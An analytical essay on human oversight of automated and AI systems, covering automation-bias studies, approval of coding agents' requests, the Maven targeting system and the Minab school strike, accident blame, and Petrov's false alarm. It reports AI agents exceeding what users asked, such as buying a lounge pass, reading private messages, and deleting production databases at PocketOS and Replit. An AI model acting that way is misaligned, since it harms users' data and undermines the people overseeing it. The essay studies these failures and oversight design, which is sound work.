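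When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded 59 per cent of the time, while students without an aid responded to the same events 97 per cent of the time. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the instruments in front of them contradicted it and were more reliable.

*Automation*, a report from the same line of research, found that performance was modestly better with an aid on events where the aid made no error. Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails. If it raised the response rate by a hypothetical 2 percentage points on ordinary events and lowered it by 38 points on events it missed, it would do more harm than good once it missed more than 5 per cent of events.

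Professionals make these errors too, not just students with little at stake in a simulator. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in airline-style cockpits and found that making some of them accountable for their performance did not significantly reduce errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared, much as the Vincennes crew remembered a descent.

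### People checking AI in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have produced very different error rates, partly because they asked people to do different things. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The cadets answered, received advice from an "AI" or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a group of young, university-educated members of the public.

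The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is doubtful because the number of trials implies that it includes trials in which people had answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI, and kept their own.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. The 27 radiologists each read 40 mammograms with a suggested cancer-risk category, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong in 12 cases. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of cases correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. These gaps overstate the harm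 from wrong suggestions because they also include the help from correct ones.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, found that AI advice generally improved performance. In about 7 per cent of cases, however, pathologists showed automation bias: they accepted wrong advice and made an error that was unlikely without it. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, although there may have been too few to detect a difference.

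In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested approval requests by having 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven and let the rest through.

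Other participants, who first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, did worse, blocking about 40 per cent. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Most participants in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome.

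*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used clearer violations. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks innocent, so the request itself gives no reason to object.

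Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which were violations. One group saw an ordinary prompt, and another saw the exact details of the action. A third group also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth group saw the same information as the third, organised around the consequence of approving.

| What reviewers saw | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
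|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| Same evidence, organised by consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Showing reviewers the instructions and full log along with the ordinary prompt cut the share of violations they approved by about two-fifths, but more than doubled the review time. It is uncertain whether organising the evidence helped further, because the interval around the estimated difference from the full log includes zero. The best-informed group still approved nearly one violation in four.

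### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of its requests for approval, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Anthropic attributes such rates partly to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

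But we would also expect a high approval rate if nearly all the requests were sound. In the hypothetical example below, two reviewers each see 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous.

| Reviewer | Safe requests refused | Dangerous requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and is slightly too cautious | 20 of 990 | 10 of 10 | 97% |
| Reads nothing and refuses 3% at random | About 30 of 990 | About 0.3 of 10 | 97% |

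The approval rate does not show whether a reviewer is good or useless. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they can be critical. However, people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, and they seldom have reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder.

To find out which reviewers catch dangerous requests, an organisation can plant one and see who refuses it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

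The testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This drop suggests fatigue, but fatigue within the session explains little of the failure. If everyone had kept up the early rate, the overall share of dangerous commands missed would have fallen only from 86 per cent to 83. The testers may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work, or may not have cared much about a project that wasn't theirs.

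Many users of agents also can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever instructions setup.py contains, which the user can't learn from the prompt however slowly they read it.

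Refusing also takes more effort than agreeing, since the user must then find another way to do the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra work.

To address this, Anthropic has another program check the agent's actions. In the same test, the program blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that it had allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total to 943.

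Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the humans doing poorly. The testers were also not working on their own code. But the planted request is a fairer measure of review than the approval rate, and the gap is too large for modest differences in motivation to explain. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense only if they review those few changes much more carefully than the testers did.

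### The arithmetic of review

The time available for each decision is easy to calculate:

seconds per decision = (reviewers × working seconds per day) ÷ (decisions per day × reviews per decision).

Anthropic estimates that a developer faces "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. Participants in Yan's study took about 8 seconds per decision, so 200 decisions would take about 26 minutes. Hossain's volunteers took 39 seconds per decision when given a full log, which would bring the total to more than two hours. A developer who uses an agent to save time will be tempted to review at the faster rate or skip the review entirely.

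The calculation gives an average time per case, so it doesn't show that some cases need much longer than others. It also sets only an upper limit on the quality of the review, since more time doesn't help a reviewer who spends it rereading a wrong document.

Claims about how long reviewers spend on each decision also need checking. Early reports on the war in Gaza suggested that Israeli officers had only seconds to review each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, more time per target would have changed little, because the reviewers were applying a permissive rule.

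### Maven and the first day of the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours they struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven's software, supplied by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and uses AI to detect possible targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a user can select a detected target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack in the same program.

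One thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long anyone looked at each target, which depends on the number of reviewers. Nobody has published that number for Iran. But Kahn and colleagues note that before the war, an American army corps using Maven matched the targeting performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people, where the cell had needed more than 2,000. The table assumes that everyone works one 12-hour shift and does nothing but review.

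| Reviewers | Time per target, one review each | Time per target, two reviews each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 200 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 2,000 | 24 hours | 12 hours |

Fourteen minutes might be enough to confirm that a missile launcher is where a recent photograph shows it, but it is probably not enough to establish what a building is used for if the file is years old. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure.

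The table probably exaggerates the pressure on the first day, because planners had years before the war to prepare and check fixed targets such as bases. The limit is more realistic for the weeks that followed. The total reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, an average of more than 400 a day.

### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was among the places hit on the first day. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives more than 170.

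The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that satellite images show separate entrances by early 2016 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. A Reuters investigation, carried in The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school had a website and had been active online for years.

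The Pentagon had not released its inquiry's findings by 26 November 2026, so accounts of how the school became a target rely on unnamed officials. Several news organisations report that such officials confirmed the United States was involved. These organisations blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

Outdated intelligence is the least disputed factor. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote a note about it. The people choosing targets never saw the note, because the systems that held the information were not connected.

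The evidence for ignored warnings comes from a CNN report carried by KEYT. CNN's sources say that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, and did so for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. This is consistent with the story of the lost note, because a commander could know that a file was old without knowing that someone had already found the error in it.

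AI's role is the most disputed part of the Minab school strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that the Pentagon's investigators listed excessive use of Maven, faulty intelligence and outdated images among the causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people.

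David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is quite possible and compatible with Bloomberg's account, because Maven could have recommended the target before a person made the decision.

Whether the strike was a case of automation bias depends on what the reviewers would have done without Maven. If the target file described the building as part of a naval base, a reviewer working from paper would probably have approved it too, and the cause would be bad information rather than excessive trust in a machine. Semafor notes that people with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. If commanders overrode a warning that the software displayed, they gave the machine's output too little weight. The strike was a case of automation bias only if somebody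 treated Maven's recommendation as a sign that the target had been checked, and nothing published so far establishes this.

Maven could still have contributed even if it biased no one. It made it possible to strike 1,000 targets in a day, which meant that 1,000 files had to be up to date, and CNN's sources say commanders could not or would not wait for the updates.

### Independent evidence and fewer cases

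Defenders of human review can fairly argue that it fails in these examples because it is done badly, and that reviewers will catch the machine's errors if they have few cases and evidence that does not come from the machine. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some support. Most of the studies it covers that found clear automation bias used online workers or unfamiliar tasks. Among experts doing their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent.

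The experiments support half of this defence.

| Reviewers | Cases each | The machine's errors they let through |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers (Anthropic) | One planted among many | 86% |
| Volunteers, ordinary prompt (Hossain) | 12 | 55% |
| Volunteers, organised evidence (Hossain) | 12 | 24% |
| People outside the software industry (Yan) | 18 | 40% |
| Cadets who answered first (Kahn) | 10 | 8% |

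Keeping the number of cases small is not enough to make review effective. Hossain's volunteers had only 12 and still approved most violations when they saw an ordinary prompt. Better evidence helped them a great deal, but other reviewers had good evidence and did not always use it. The radiologists had the mammogram itself, only 40 cases and, in some instances, long experience, and Skitka's students had instruments that were never wrong.

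The cadets, who formed their own opinion before they heard the machine's answer, did best. Answering first may be the most useful part of the design, because a person who has already answered has to notice a disagreement. The comparison is rough, since the tasks and the people also differed. Answering first also gives up most of the time the machine was meant to save, because a target reviewer who must work out what a building is before seeing Maven's answer repeats the analyst's work.

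Review is also harder when errors are rare. Half of the requests in Hossain's experiment were violations, while in ordinary work nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a developer gets 200 requests a day, one of them dangerous, and performs as well as the volunteers who had organised evidence. She would refuse about 28 of the 199 harmless requests (14 per cent) and have a 76 per cent chance of refusing the dangerous one. On average, she would refuse about 37 harmless requests for each dangerous one she stopped. Few people would keep this up for a week, and the easiest way to reduce the false alarms is to check requests less carefully.

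In the Minab case, independent evidence was freely available, but someone would have had to look outside the target file to find it. If a proper check took two hours per site, 167 people could have checked 1,000 sites in one 12-hour shift. That is a small number of people for the American armed forces, which could also have struck fewer targets on the first day.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Software can compare thousands of images with their files and pick out the few that need a person's attention. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the targeting platform already contained alerts about old intelligence in February, and that commanders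 could bypass them.

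## Operator error, design error and organisational failure

Semafor's sources said humans, not AI, were to blame for the Minab strike. That could mean that somebody's decision helped cause the deaths, that somebody behaved badly, or that somebody should answer for it in court. People often conflate these claims when they say "the human failed", but each needs different evidence.

### Cause, blame and liability

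An act contributed to an accident if the accident would not have happened without it. Most accidents have several causes by this test, which does not rank them. Elaine Herzberg would probably have lived if the Uber operator had watched the road, if Uber had left Volvo's emergency braking on, or if she had let the car pass before crossing. Better software would also have saved her, according to a simulation that Uber ran for the NTSB investigation. In the simulation, Uber's September 2018 software recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

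A person is to blame only if they fell short of what others could reasonably expect of someone in that position. Legal liability depends on what the law allows a court to do. Under strict liability, for example, a company must pay for certain harms even if it took every reasonable precaution.

The NTSB officially determines causes without assigning fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. But it names a "probable cause" and lists the rest as contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the Tempe investigation, Green argues that this wording implies blame anyway. He thinks investigators tend to pick whatever happened last, a convention he traces to Jerome Lederer, an early American air-safety official. By that rule, Herzberg's crossing should also have been a probable cause, since it happened just as late as the operator's lapse.

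Lederer himself came to dislike the label "pilot error". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) notes that by 1974 he was arguing that the label did not explain why an accident had happened.

The same convention underlies the well-known statistic that human error is involved in 94 per cent of road crashes. Green points out that the American road-safety agency that produced the figure counted crashes in which the driver had the last chance to avoid a collision. The agency warned against reading the figure as a measure of cause or fault.

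### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the operator erred. When the Uber operator was sentenced, the prosecutor told the judge that the operator "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road (Newsday (2023)). She knew the rule against phones and could have obeyed it, but did not. This is a good reason to hold her responsible, but the only preventive measure this explanation suggests is finding a more careful operator for the same job.

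Hawley attributes the error to the design of the job. He considers reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects, because people are bad at staying vigilant and at following the situation closely enough to know when to step in. He describes a "dangerous middle ground" in which people are still needed at critical moments but automation leaves them poorly prepared to help. An Army general who asked for his advice after the 2003 shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's view doesn't mean that every failure is inevitable, since some Patriot crews held their fire that year.

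The sociologist Charles Perrow looked beyond the operator's job to the whole system. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) drew on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, an accident Elish also recounts.

1. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of feedwater, and the reactor shut itself down.
2. A relief valve opened, as designed, but then jammed, and cooling water drained away.
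3. Backup water could not get through, because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed this.
4. The operators had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps.

More than a third of the uranium core melted. Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and are so tightly coupled that one failure quickly sets off the next. He called them "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are common.

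Hawley applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to Patriot, and it fits the F/A-18 shootdown well. Putting the launchers on standby was a precaution and readying them was a routine order, but combined with a false missile track and the automatic mode, these steps killed a pilot. The theory fits the Uber crash badly, because Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers and had already caught some operators using phones. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, refused to call the crash an accident because it was "predictable and avoidable". In Perrow's theory, no amount of care would prevent every normal accident, so managers are partly excused, but they have no such excuse for ignoring a known hazard, which is an ordinary management failure.

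Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe are more hopeful than Perrow. They studied what they call high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, which perform well in complex and unpredictable conditions. According to Hawley, their staff stay wary and look for small errors before these can grow. He says that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. He adds that some of the organisations that do meet it had to develop subcultures at odds with the institutions around them.

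These examples do not refute Perrow, because an accident can be inevitable in the long run and still be rare. They may also be hard to copy, because a flight-deck crew handles real aircraft every working day and a Patriot crew seldom fires at anything. Good habits in one team do not automatically spread to the next. The Gettysburg's crew kept resetting a faulty IFF system without telling their superiors while the ship was escorting an aircraft carrier, the standard example of high reliability.

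### The verdicts on the Vincennes and Patriot crews

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains a separate verdict from each senior reviewer. Fogarty recommended no action against anyone. Crist agreed that Captain Rogers had made the right decision on the information he had, but issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser for not making sure that what he told Rogers was accurate.

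Crowe found no "culpable conduct" aboard the ship and asked for the letter to be withdrawn, and Carlucci withdrew it on 19 August 1988. Crowe argued that a letter of this kind was meant as a private lesson that would not affect an officer's career, which the publicity had made impossible. He also argued that the adviser had acted reasonably, since nobody can double-check every report in battle. Yet in the same document he wrote that the adviser or the officer coordinating air defence should "clearly" confirm important reports, and gave descending altitude as his example. Crowe presented this as a lesson for the future, though it was very close to what Crist had criticised as a fault.

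Crowe wrote that Iran "must bear the principal responsibility" because its boats had started the gun battle and its authorities had let an airliner fly into it. His claim that Iran started the fighting was weaker than the public could know in 1988, because the published report left out the ship's entry into Iranian waters. He also called Iran's actions the "proximate cause", although that term usually refers to the last event in a chain of causes, which was the crew's decision to fire. He called the airliner's failure to monitor the distress channel "significantly negligent", but Fogarty's team thought the pilot was probably busy with air traffic control.

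Central Command reached a similar verdict on the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* reports that it cleared the Patriot crew, disciplined nobody, and said a failure in the aircraft's IFF had led Patriot to misidentify it. The British inquiry gave much more weight to the software's loose criteria for identifying missiles.

Only the F/A-18 shootdown led to a recommendation to punish someone on the Patriot side. An Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director because, in its view, he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the interceptors. Hawley calls this "an obvious example of hindsight bias", the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how easily others could have foreseen it. He thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

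Hawley's charge is plausible but unproven. A fair test would be to give other officers the same data at the same speed, without telling them what the target was, and count how many abort. Officers at the battery that spared White's wingman were able to recognise this kind of error, but they had longer to look. The board also singled out the last and shortest chance to save White, rather than the earlier decision to leave batteries in automatic mode.

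### The verdicts on the Uber crash

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". Landsberg also attributed "complacency" to Uber itself, which had removed the second operator partly because testing was going so well.

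The NTSB also faulted Arizona's oversight. Seventeen days before the crash, the governor ordered companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare in writing that, among other things, the cars could reach a reasonably safe state if the system failed. Uber sent no declaration because companies with a person in the car were exempt. Arizona thus accepted a person in the seat as a substitute for evidence of safety, although it had no process for verifying the declarations it did require.

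Prosecutors pursued the operator but not the company. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor of another Arizona county. In her letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. She also thought the dashboard video probably misrepresented what had happened, and asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019).

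Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Newsday reports that her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame, saying a crash was inevitable without a second employee in the car.

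Her lawyers also said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone, while the television programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. If so, Uber's communications had helped to distract her. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish, an anthropologist, compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone. A crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and she argues that the operator can absorb blame to protect the technology.

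1. Automation spreads control over an action among designers, managers, regulators and the operator.
2. The operator often has too little knowledge, time or authority to control the outcome.
3. The rules for assigning responsibility have not kept up. American aviation rules, for example, still make the pilot "directly responsible" for an aircraft that software flies most of the time.
4. After a well-publicised accident, the press and officials concentrate on the person nearest to it.
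5. That person therefore takes more blame than their control justifies, and the technology appears sound.

Her best evidence for the third step is how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even though people are bad at sudden takeovers. If an accident arises from the interaction between pilot and software, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot counts as having failed.

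Elish doesn't claim that anyone has to plan this, or that it always happens. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated it. The manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was because the accidents came to light only after months of inquiry, and because the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault. Her argument concerns public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, so a court's verdict tests it only indirectly.

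| Person nearest the harm | Control over the outcome | Official blame | Does the argument fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes air-warfare adviser | Could have read the altitude on his console | Censure issued, then withdrawn; Crowe blamed Iran | No |
| Patriot crew, Tornado | Had seconds to a minute and a false label on screen | None for the crew; Central Command cited the Tornado's IFF | No |
| Tactical director, F/A-18 | Gave the order, then had seconds to abort | Army board recommended a reprimand; Central Command saw no case for discipline | Partly |
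| Uber operator | Had working brakes and two to four seconds | Convicted; company not charged | In the result, but she had real control |

The tactical director best fits Elish's claim that blame lands on the operator, because the board blamed him for missing a chance that lasted seconds, in a system whose mode he may not have known. In the Vincennes and Tornado cases, the American military was judging its own people and equipment, and largely cleared both. It placed much of the responsibility on Iran, an airliner's pilot and a British transponder. Elish's claim that blame moves away from the technology therefore holds up better than her claim about operators. Uber's operator had no institution to defend her, and once prosecutors had cleared the company, its interests no longer matched hers.

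### The attentive operator

The NTSB found that Uber's operator could probably have avoided or softened the crash by paying attention, which is the obvious objection to calling her a moral crumple zone. If so, the second step of Elish's argument fails in the case that made it famous. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but an operator who was watching the road would not have needed to respond instantly.

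Green disputes the finding and thinks that some normal drivers would have hit Herzberg too. He is probably right, since a driver with slow reactions would have had almost no margin. But an estimate that an attentive driver would *probably* have stopped already allows for some who would not. His better argument is that the operator had a few seconds to prevent the death, whereas Uber had months, large resources and expert knowledge of how people behave when they supervise machines.

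Green goes too far when he calls her behaviour inevitable. The research shows that attention lapses, not that everyone in her position would stream a television programme. Landsberg counted 23 glances at the phone in the last three minutes. However, a lapse can be avoidable for each person and still be close to certain for their employer. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company has 100 operators and each has a 2 per cent chance of a serious lapse in any month. Each will go about four years between lapses on average, but the chance that at least one of them lapses in a given month is

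1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87 per cent.

This figure doesn't excuse an operator's lapse, but a company that planned as if operators never lapse is also at fault.

Luck also affected who went to court. The operator's 26.5-second look down on her first lap harmed nobody, and Uber responded to the other phone breaches it caught by retraining or dismissing the operators. Philosophers call it moral luck when people are judged partly by results outside their control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) cites the classic essays on moral luck, by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel, in its account of how people should oversee AI agents. The 26.5-second look was just as careless as the fatal one, and a company, unlike a prosecutor, can act on it before anyone is hurt.

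The operator therefore deserved some blame, and Elish's argument holds only in a weaker form. The outcome is troubling because the operator alone faced criminal punishment for a death to which Uber's decisions had also contributed. It is hard to judge whether the law allowed any other outcome, because Polk did not explain her decision.

### Who answers for an AI agent's damage

When an AI agent deletes a database, there may be no operator to blame. After the PocketOS deletion, the founder blamed Cursor and Railway, Railway pointed to the token's broad permissions, and some readers blamed the founder. The agent also "confessed", which made it another candidate for blame. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) warns against blaming agents. It argues that when regulators write as if agents decide or understand, accountability shifts to a subject that does not exist. Blaming the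 machine then protects the people behind it, which is the reverse of what Elish described.

The paper proposes strict liability that falls entirely on the people who configure an agent. Companies could then no longer defend themselves by saying that the agent had reasoned its own way to the mistake. It also recommends that investigators rely on records that the surrounding software makes at the time, not on the agent's later account of itself.

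Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide whether anyone was careless, but it would still have to decide who configured the agent. PocketOS created the token and left it in a file. Cursor built the tool that let the agent send the deletion request without asking. Railway designed an API that deleted data at once. If "configure" means only the customer's settings, the rule would put the whole loss on PocketOS, a small company that had mostly accepted its suppliers' defaults. A better rule might give the largest share to whoever could have prevented the loss most cheaply. That could well have been Railway, which already had a 48-hour delay and only needed to extend it to deletions made through the API.

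A provider can gain from having a nominal human supervisor who catches nothing if the arrangement shifts liability away from the provider. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with earlier technological disasters, argues that the phrase "human in the loop" moves liability to users and contractors while providers disclaim the harm. In its example, a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines, and the blame falls on the nurse whose job is now to check it.

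*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that requiring a human in the loop may not settle who is responsible, because agents may make hundreds of decisions across a network and companies can save money by removing the supervisors. Negligence law would probably fill only part of the gap, it argues, because negligence generally requires that a careful person could have foreseen the harm, and agents are so complex that their users often cannot predict what they will do.

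That difficulty shrinks as accidents accumulate, because a careful person needs to foresee only the general kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. Few people could have predicted that an agent would find a token for web domains and use it to delete a storage volume. But by April 2026 the Replit deletion had been public for nine months, so a company that gave an agent access to its only copy of some data could no longer easily claim that nobody had foreseen such a loss.

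## When people did stop the machine, and what failures alone can prove

By April 2026, published accounts described how an AI agent had deleted live data at Replit. Far less had been published about deletions that developers noticed and refused, because refused commands rarely make the news. The same bias affects the main cases in the earlier sections, which became well known because a supervisor failed to prevent harm. A fair test of human oversight also needs cases in which a person stopped an automated error or overruled a machine that was right.

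### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow, where he checked warnings from Oko, a new network of Soviet satellites that watched American missile fields. Petrov described the night in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded, a red screen showed the word "launch", and the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The system then showed four more launches, and the alert changed to "missile strike". Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

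He had several reasons for doubt. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that he expected an American attack to be massive and decided that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. The alert had also passed 28 or 29 levels of checking, which struck him as too good to be true. Operators watching for missiles by other means told him they had registered none. He also knew the software well, because fine-tuning it was his main job. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) notes that Oko had entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

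The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only as they rose above the horizon, which gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites were meant to give about 30. For roughly the first 15 minutes after a real launch, the radars would have shown nothing.

The small number of missiles was better evidence, but Petrov was lucky to have it. Forden and colleagues think high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, and that each new "launch" was a reflection from another cloud. A few hundred such reflections would have removed his best reason for doubt.

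Accounts differ most on what Petrov could do. According to the BBC, the decision was his, and a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain if he had confirmed the attack. Petrov himself believed that "nobody would be able to correct my mistake". But Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces who co-wrote the 2000 article, says in Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025) that Petrov could neither approve nor stop a launch. Alerts went up automatically through several higher command centres, and Soviet leaders would have fired only after nuclear explosions on their own soil. Podvig's version is more convincing because it is based on how the whole command system worked, and Petrov could not see most of that system from the bunker.

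Petrov, who kept silent for ten years, is the only source for most of what happened inside the bunker. The evidence for the false alarm itself is stronger. Forden and colleagues calculated that, seen from the satellite, the sun was directly behind the base when the siren sounded, and the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle the next year. This evidence cannot confirm what Petrov was thinking. He later put the odds that the alert was false at 50-50, so he was much less certain than the popular story suggests.

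Petrov met three of the four conditions for stopping an error. His screen was wrong, but he knew enough from other sources to doubt it. He had minutes to think, although he felt that every second of delay took time from the country's leaders. The siren got his attention in time, whereas the Uber car's alarm came too late. His means of stopping the system was the weakest of the four, because he could only telephone his superiors and try to persuade them. His call gave them useful evidence, but it probably did not prevent a war by itself.

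### The American false alarms of June 1980

Declassified documents give a fuller record of an earlier American case, which *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs minute by minute. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The cause was a 47-cent computer chip inserting the digit 2 into messages from NORAD, the North American air defence command.

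The officers on duty could also see data directly from satellites and radars, which showed no attack. But Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to start their engines about two minutes after the first false reading. A minute later, NORAD reported that all was clear, but the alert continued. At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference, although everyone involved was reportedly convinced by then that the data were false. A flying command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2:57. Three days later, the same fault sent the bomber crews back to their aircraft.

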